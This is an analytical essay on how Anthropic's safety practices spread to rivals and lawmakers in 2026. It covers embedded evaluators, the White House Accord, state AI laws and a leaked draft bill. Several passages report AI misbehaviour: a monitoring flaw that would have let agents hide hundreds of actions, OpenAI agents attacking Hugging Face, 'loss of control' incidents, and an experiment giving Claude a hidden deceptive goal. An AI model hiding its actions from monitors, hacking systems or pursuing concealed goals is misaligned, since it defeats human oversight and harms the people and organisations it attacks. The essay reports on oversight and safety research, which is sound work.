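Government pressure is a weaker explanation for these restrictions. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, four weeks before the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and six AI companies. Google restricted Argon at about the time it signed the Accord, which covers controls and audits but not who may use a model. Google's reasons are harder to establish than OpenAI's.

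### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access". Zvi Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and it is the clearest case of a rival publicly promising to match Anthropic.

Outside testing often happens shortly before a release, as when METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Amodei wanted evaluators who would stay on to check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

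But outsiders were already working inside both companies. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

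METR's staff started work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The September pledges therefore extended something METR was already trying at both companies. METR had also supplied much of the thinking behind the RSP, so in both cases Anthropic publicly and prominently committed to an idea it had not developed alone.

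### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators could see this information and publish their conclusions.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted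 material.

Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

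During its first long stay at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, which was an awkward finding for Anthropic. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Over eleven weeks, they had conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they know that evidence is missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions.

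### The White House Accord

Trump and the six companies signed the Accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

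- controls on what their models can do, including checks that the models do not hack into systems unintentionally
- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and oversees repairs

The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal of 17 days earlier but is much less demanding. Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms, so a narrow review might satisfy the Accord without giving anyone the access an employee has.

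The government cannot enforce the agreement, although the agreement's measures could later become law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes it as voluntary. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the administration and the companies a reason to act, regardless of Amodei's essay.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

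| Company and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological risks | A narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' controls | Six staff for four months; approved employees | Two reports, with redactions |
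| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models and researchers | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI does not define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

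METR works at both companies, but on different terms. At Anthropic it can look into risks and safety practices across the company. At OpenAI its first assessment covers one training run, and they have yet to agree on the scope of a second. The first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators was to check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, and Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has that job.

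The rules also restrict contact with staff. If an employee not approved by OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without seeing ordinary staff conversations, evaluators may not learn which questions to ask.

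OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

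Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired along with two other safety researchers, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but he also knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

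Even generous access has practical limits. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

By November, OpenAI was under more pressure than when Altman made his pledge. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example seems to have prompted the promise of employee-like access, but incidents and political pressure better explain why OpenAI set up a programme. OpenAI has not yet matched the most intrusive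 part of Anthropic's example.

### Promises to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei also asked developers to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training. He wanted companies to have enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to have enough time to confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If companies slowed down together, none would have to give up its commercial position.

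OpenAI's leaders supported the goal, and the company later described its work as a contribution to "future pacing efforts". Anthropic, OpenAI and four other developers and chipmakers signed the Accord. None of its four layers sets a speed limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

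OpenAI paused work on parts of Astra in August, after the Hugging Face attack. That was a month before Amodei's essay, so the pause cannot have been a response to the essay. OpenAI also paused training that autumn, after the essay but also after more trouble with its own agents. These pauses are better evidence that a company will slow down after a serious failure than that it will follow a rival's example.

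Anthropic had not visibly slowed down either. METR's estimate that the pace had doubled covers the period up to October, but many of the models it is based on predate Amodei's call. Nathan Calvin criticised the company for computing deals worth $500 billion and for spending heavily to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered that these were ordinary business decisions that predated the essay. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI and Google had also released new models, including Astra 6.2 and Gemini Neon, which Mowshowitz discusses in a weekly review.

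### OpenAI takes the lead on measurement

OpenAI was the first to act, on 22 November, when Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. He asked other developers to adopt the measure. He acknowledged that competitors would see from the figures where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

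The scores are log-perplexities, so lower numbers mean better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

These figures gave outsiders new evidence about the speed of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A limit set within that range could therefore start to restrict developers soon after they agreed to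 it.

Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he wrote about shared safety measures, so Anthropic's call probably influenced the proposal. But OpenAI supplied a number that companies could use to define a limit, and it disclosed commercially sensitive information to do so. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

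Neither OpenAI's post nor the early coverage named another developer that had agreed to the proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the makers of open-weight models would accept a cap. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's more effective protections does not clearly oblige it to follow OpenAI, because publishing a measurement is not itself a protection.

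## From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Anthropic's competitors don't have to adopt its safeguards unless a law requires them to. In its February 2026 review of the RSP, Anthropic said that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks. It said the principles behind voluntary policies, including its own, had helped inform these rules.

### What the laws require

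California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the California Legislature's summary, they must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report violations.

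Unlike a voluntary policy, SB 53 legally requires a developer to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. Skipping that test would break the law. But because the developer writes the framework, it can make the duty easier to meet by promising a less demanding test.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no capability threshold, so each developer decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

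New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. From 1 January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). New York's financial regulator can write further rules and enforce the Act, which could make it stricter over time than California's law. The legislature passed a more demanding version in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker text after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original with California's wording. New York therefore had a model in California's law, which the industry could also request as a milder alternative.

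The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The reporting duty is not entirely clear, because the Act's definition of an incident suits complete AI systems better than the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues for reading the definition according to its purpose.

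| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | A summary, where needed to reduce risk |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bring in independent evaluators | No | No | In many cases |
| Capability threshold set by law | No | No | No; developers define their own risk tiers |
| Power to stop a release | None in the law itself | None in the law itself | None in the code; the European Commission has one under the AI Act |

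Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) groups it with the California and New York laws but does not describe its duties, so we can't tell from the article whether Illinois also copied the framework model.

These two state laws adopted the RSP's form but left out its most demanding element, the original promise to pause training.

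Anthropic complies with its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change the RSP without changing what it must legally do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called the framework weaker than the RSP and said it had no binding provisions on models that a company uses only internally. Amodei defended it as a way to keep the flexibility the company needs.

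### Anthropic's part in the state laws

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July 2024, Anthropic declined to support the bill without amendments. It wanted California to penalise companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the amendments, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

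In a 2026 essay, Amodei explained the company's caution. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws could have required work that did little for safety. The worry is reasonable, but the RSP's if-then commitments were meant to solve this problem.

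After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to implement that report and was much narrower than SB 1047. The bill's official sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. AI companies were divided over it. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim describe Anthropic as an early proponent that would have preferred a consistent federal approach.

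In the October reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 when this was politically dangerous for the company. He adds that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed and was not what limited the bill's strength. Calvin's organisation had sponsored SB 53, so Calvin was well placed to dispute this. Still, it is Amodei's own account of negotiations that mostly took place in private.

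Several other people and groups can therefore claim some credit for the legislation. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models before Anthropic backed any bill, and the working group supplied the recommendations. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. By 2025 most leading American developers had also published frameworks, so lawmakers could require a common practice without copying Anthropic. Anthropic's most distinctive contribution was probably its endorsement of SB 53, which made it harder for opponents to argue that no frontier developer could accept the bill.

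### Hubinger's argument about regulation

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies in 2023, arguing that they could lead to regulation. When version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, he wrote that the strategy had always depended heavily on regulation. He now thought it "extremely unlikely" that governments would adopt it and concluded that people should put less faith in the strategy. In his view, version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

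The two-firm game supports the first part of his argument, because a pause is about the most expensive safeguard there is and so is among the least likely to spread without a law.

Some critics argued that Anthropic was partly responsible for the political climate, because Amodei's earlier statements against pausing had helped make a pause politically impossible. They said that a company that could not keep a safety promise should have told the public so, loudly, and called for everyone to pause.

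Hubinger's forecast was reasonable in February 2026. SB 53 and the EU code already existed but did not require anyone to stop. A Trump executive order had also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

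In June, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require outside evaluation of frontier models. After the attack on Hugging Face, eight states asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing more advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and their Senate leader's office promised to make AI a top priority.

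Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now work with the Democrats on safety. Hubinger's "extremely unlikely" now looks too pessimistic, although the law he had in mind may still fail.

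Even if the legislation passes, the RSP will deserve only part of the credit, because AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers did far more to change the politics than Anthropic's capability thresholds did.

### The leaked draft bill

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the law to do more than require transparency. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was calling for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that developers also publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators, which goes beyond California and New York law. It said that any federal override of state laws (preemption) should be "surgical".

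On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would allow the government to block a model, but only through several steps:

1. An independent evaluator finds that a model poses an imminent risk and tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.
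2. The Commerce Department asks a federal court to suspend the model and makes its own detailed case. No other federal agency may suspend it.
3. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A cyberattack likely to cost $900 million and kill 40 people would fall below both limits. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the draft left out other harms, such as fraud.

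The bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim writes that it would have affected SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would override similar laws, but Anthropic's draft also aimed to stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. State courts can already order companies to stop dangerous conduct, so Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. He also objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.

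Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the rules for evaluators. Because evaluators would need no government licence, he expected them to compete by offering developers the least demanding audit at the lowest price, which would be a race to the bottom.

Bullock was otherwise one of the draft's more sympathetic readers. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including evaluators' access to information. Bullock also saw a safety-minded reason to limit the government's emergency powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon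 in February, before forcing the suspension in June.

That fear may explain the high bar for federal action, but it less clearly justifies taking powers away from the states. Anthropic's June framework had said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, argued that the draft failed this test and was weaker in places than existing state law.

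### Anthropic's reply and the November principles

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. He wanted to make clear that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

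Cimino conceded less on blocking models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's argument that courts should apply a meaningful standard to such a substantial power, though not one so high that nobody could ever use it. Cimino noted that the damage limits came from California law but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a big improvement but thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the draft's limits. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

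In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
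3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. For example, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The essay departs from the draft on the points that had caused the most anger. Outside testers would need a licence, and "unacceptable risk" could cover much more than an imminent catastrophe. Federal law would mainly set a floor that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability. But he doubted that the first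 three principles would have much force without more detail, because a developer could meet a requirement to write a risk report without being candid.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of the fourth principle to itself. It now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

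A day after the essay appeared, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei calls them an early outline, and much will depend on how Anthropic turns them into a bill. In October, Anthropic's general promise of surgical preemption had become a draft that would have overridden most of SB 53.

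## Whether influence requires a leading model and commercial success

Congress had not acted on Amodei's proposals by the start of December, but politicians and rival executives had responded to them. Amodei believes such attention depends on Anthropic's place in the industry. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the forces he relies on are "hugely more effective" when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

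Anthropic's argument has three steps:

1. Safety research needs frontier models, so a company that wants to do this research has to build them.
2. Rivals and officials listen to companies whose models and sales matter to them.
3. Only a company that pays its own way can prove that others could afford to be careful.

Money matters to the first step as well as the last, because frontier models are expensive. According to Vox, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, compared with more than $11 billion at OpenAI, and a leaked pitch deck showed that it wanted up to $5 billion more within two years.

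In his November essay, Amodei acknowledged a drawback of this position, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. The dispute is therefore one of degree, since a company just behind the leader gives up some influence but also does less to speed up the field.

### Research on frontier models

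In 2023 Vox described an experiment in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to make a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Researchers would then apply a standard training method based on human preferences and see whether the deception survived. Kaplan suggested that it might disappear because deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the researchers might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

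An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment through an API, because it involved retraining the model. Anthropic's newer biological filters also need more than API access, since their first stage reads Claude's internal calculations. Both support Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need access to the internals of advanced models.

But researchers can study a model closely without owning it. Staff from METR and Redwood Research found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system while working inside the company. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Governments can negotiate access. NIST, the American standards agency, announced agreements giving its AI Safety Institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The institute would also work with both companies on ways to test the models and reduce their risks.

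Owning a frontier model still has advantages. A developer can start a new training run to test an idea, and nobody else decides what it may study. Outsiders depend on developers for access. OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo Research may freely interview, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If every frontier developer refused access, outsiders would have to rely on weaker models.

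Even so, the research argument doesn't require the best model in the world. A company a few months behind would meet most of the same dangers a few months later. But it would lose the chance to study them before anybody else released a model that posed them, which matters most when a dangerous ability appears suddenly.

### What a leading model did in Washington

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked a Biden order that told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government. By May 2026, his administration was considering safety standards of its own. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose skill at attacking software persuaded officials that it was a risk to national security.

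Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, also calls Mythos the true catalyst. He contrasts the administration's plans with a July 2025 speech in which Trump compared AI to a beautiful baby and warned against "foolish rules". The White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a proposed order that would have created a formal government review of new models. Trump then postponed the order, and the White House made the review voluntary. Alberto mentions two other influences. David Sacks, a strong opponent of regulation, had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, and worries about jobs, privacy and mental health had spread to both parties.

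This is the strongest evidence that having a leading model brings political influence. However, officials were impressed by the model's ability to hack, rather than by Anthropic's safety policy or sales. An OpenAI model with the same ability would probably have alarmed them too, and OpenAI had one by August. Anthropic may therefore have changed the government's mind some months sooner, but the dangerous ability also arrived sooner as a result.

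Officials also responded in ways that Anthropic did not want. The White House opposed its plan to extend access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, and in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous would release Fable, then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want.

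In September, Anthropic again found it easier to meet officials than to persuade them. Three days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, discussed AI risks with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that Trump had meanwhile dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", and that the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic, had not changed its stance on the company.

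The White House Accord gave frontier companies a more lasting role. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The meetings include Meta and xAI, neither of which leads the field, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, but not METR or Apollo Research. A company evidently has to be important to the industry to take part, but it doesn't have to lead it.

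### Whether rivals followed faster

Rivals responded to Anthropic more quickly as it grew. OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023. When Anthropic made its offer to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman promised the same day to match it. This fits Amodei's belief that a leading company has more influence over the others.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI can make a promise in an afternoon but needs months to write a framework. Altman also had other reasons to respond quickly in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

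The earlier case fits poorly with Amodei's argument. Other developers have imitated the RSP more widely than any other part of Anthropic's example, yet Anthropic published it when its best model, Claude 2, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Any influence the policy had on OpenAI that year did not come from Anthropic having the strongest model.

### Proof that a careful company can survive

A nonprofit that designs a safeguard can't show that a business can use it and still succeed commercially. Anthropic has shown to some degree that a business can. It withheld Mythos from most customers for months and lost the goodwill of some biologists because of its filters, but still grew into a publicly traded company.

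Amodei stresses how much these decisions cost, which suggests that Anthropic succeeded despite its caution. Rivals could reasonably conclude that customers buy Claude because it performs well, which is not the lesson Anthropic intends. In the two-firm game, a rival copies a safeguard only if the reward for having it exceeds its cost plus the lost business. The leader's healthy sales don't show that this condition is met.

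Companies behind the leader may also learn less from its example. Customers will sometimes wait for the best model because nobody else sells anything as good, but they have less reason to wait for the third best. A third-place company that delayed a release and still prospered would be better evidence that ordinary competitors can be careful and still succeed. Anthropic was closer to third place in 2023, when investors valued it at $4.1 billion and it had already promised to limit its own scaling.

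### Influence without a frontier model

METR developed the idea behind scaling policies without a frontier model of its own, but it needed a developer to try the idea, and Anthropic was the first to do so. The two organizations also had some connection through Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the idea. Vox listed him among the first five members of the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board.

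METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research have also affected how developers work. OpenAI says that findings from METR and Redwood led it to patch its safeguards. Apollo won the right to disclose limits on its reports, and other assessors can now ask for the same right. In California, the three official sponsors of SB 53 were advocacy groups, none of which had its own model. Technical ideas have also reached developers from more distant sources. For example, Google's researchers cited a 2001 technique in their work on probes for Gemini.

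Employees have put pressure on companies from inside. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people who worked at frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked the American government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* more than six weeks later, so he was joining a campaign that staff at several companies had already started.

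Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew much attention when he resigned from Anthropic that September. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). The Straits Times credits his departure, which came in the same week as Amodei's essay, with helping to bring worries about AI into the mainstream.

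People probably listened to Coxon and the petitioners partly because they had worked on frontier models. Their influence therefore owes something to companies like Anthropic, but it didn't require any one company to be ahead. The assessors' influence also depends on developers giving them access. Outsiders can supply ideas, find faults and press for laws, but they need at least one company near the frontier to adopt a new practice. Anthropic did this for METR in 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger model.

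### The alleged promise to stay behind

Some of Anthropic's early supporters thought it had promised never to take the lead. The company had given them reason to think so by keeping the first Claude out of wide release in 2022. When it began to offer the model, it approved each user at first. Its restraint did not prevent a race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But few people outside Anthropic knew what it was holding back, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a public example would have worked.

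Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a similar impression. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, had written that the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding a race. A summary of a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change*, makes the broader accusation that Anthropic's leadership repeatedly led early investors, staff and others to expect only "second-best" models.

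Accounts differ on whether Anthropic said it would avoid advancing the state of the art. One employee recalled looking into the company's strategy before joining and never concluding that it would refuse to do so. He understood that the company would think carefully about each release and improve its models for the sake of safety research. Even some critics accept that Anthropic never made a firm public commitment not to advance the state of the art.

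The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it set "new industry benchmarks" across a wide range of tasks. Critics saw this as a broken promise. Defenders answered that the model was only slightly better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, that it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4, and that OpenAI would soon release something stronger. In their view, Anthropic had caught up with the frontier but had not moved it far. The company's marketing made this defence harder by presenting Claude 3 as ahead of its competitors.

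Defenders also said that the RSP had settled the matter six months earlier. The policy limited Anthropic's scaling according to its safeguards, not the strength of other companies' models, so a company following it could take the lead as long as its safeguards were ready. But the policy did not announce a change of plan, and someone who already believed that Anthropic would stay behind could have read it as an additional limit.

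The critics are more convincing on this last point. Anthropic left room for two readings of its intentions, and one of its defenders conceded that the more cautious reading had helped its reputation among people worried about AI. The evidence that Anthropic deliberately deceived people is weaker, because it rests mainly on memories of private conversations. The episode also bears on Amodei's present argument, because if a reputation for restraint helped Anthropic win early support, the company gained influence by seeming content not to lead.

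By 2026, Anthropic left little doubt that it thought it had a leading model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

### Second place and the value of a lead

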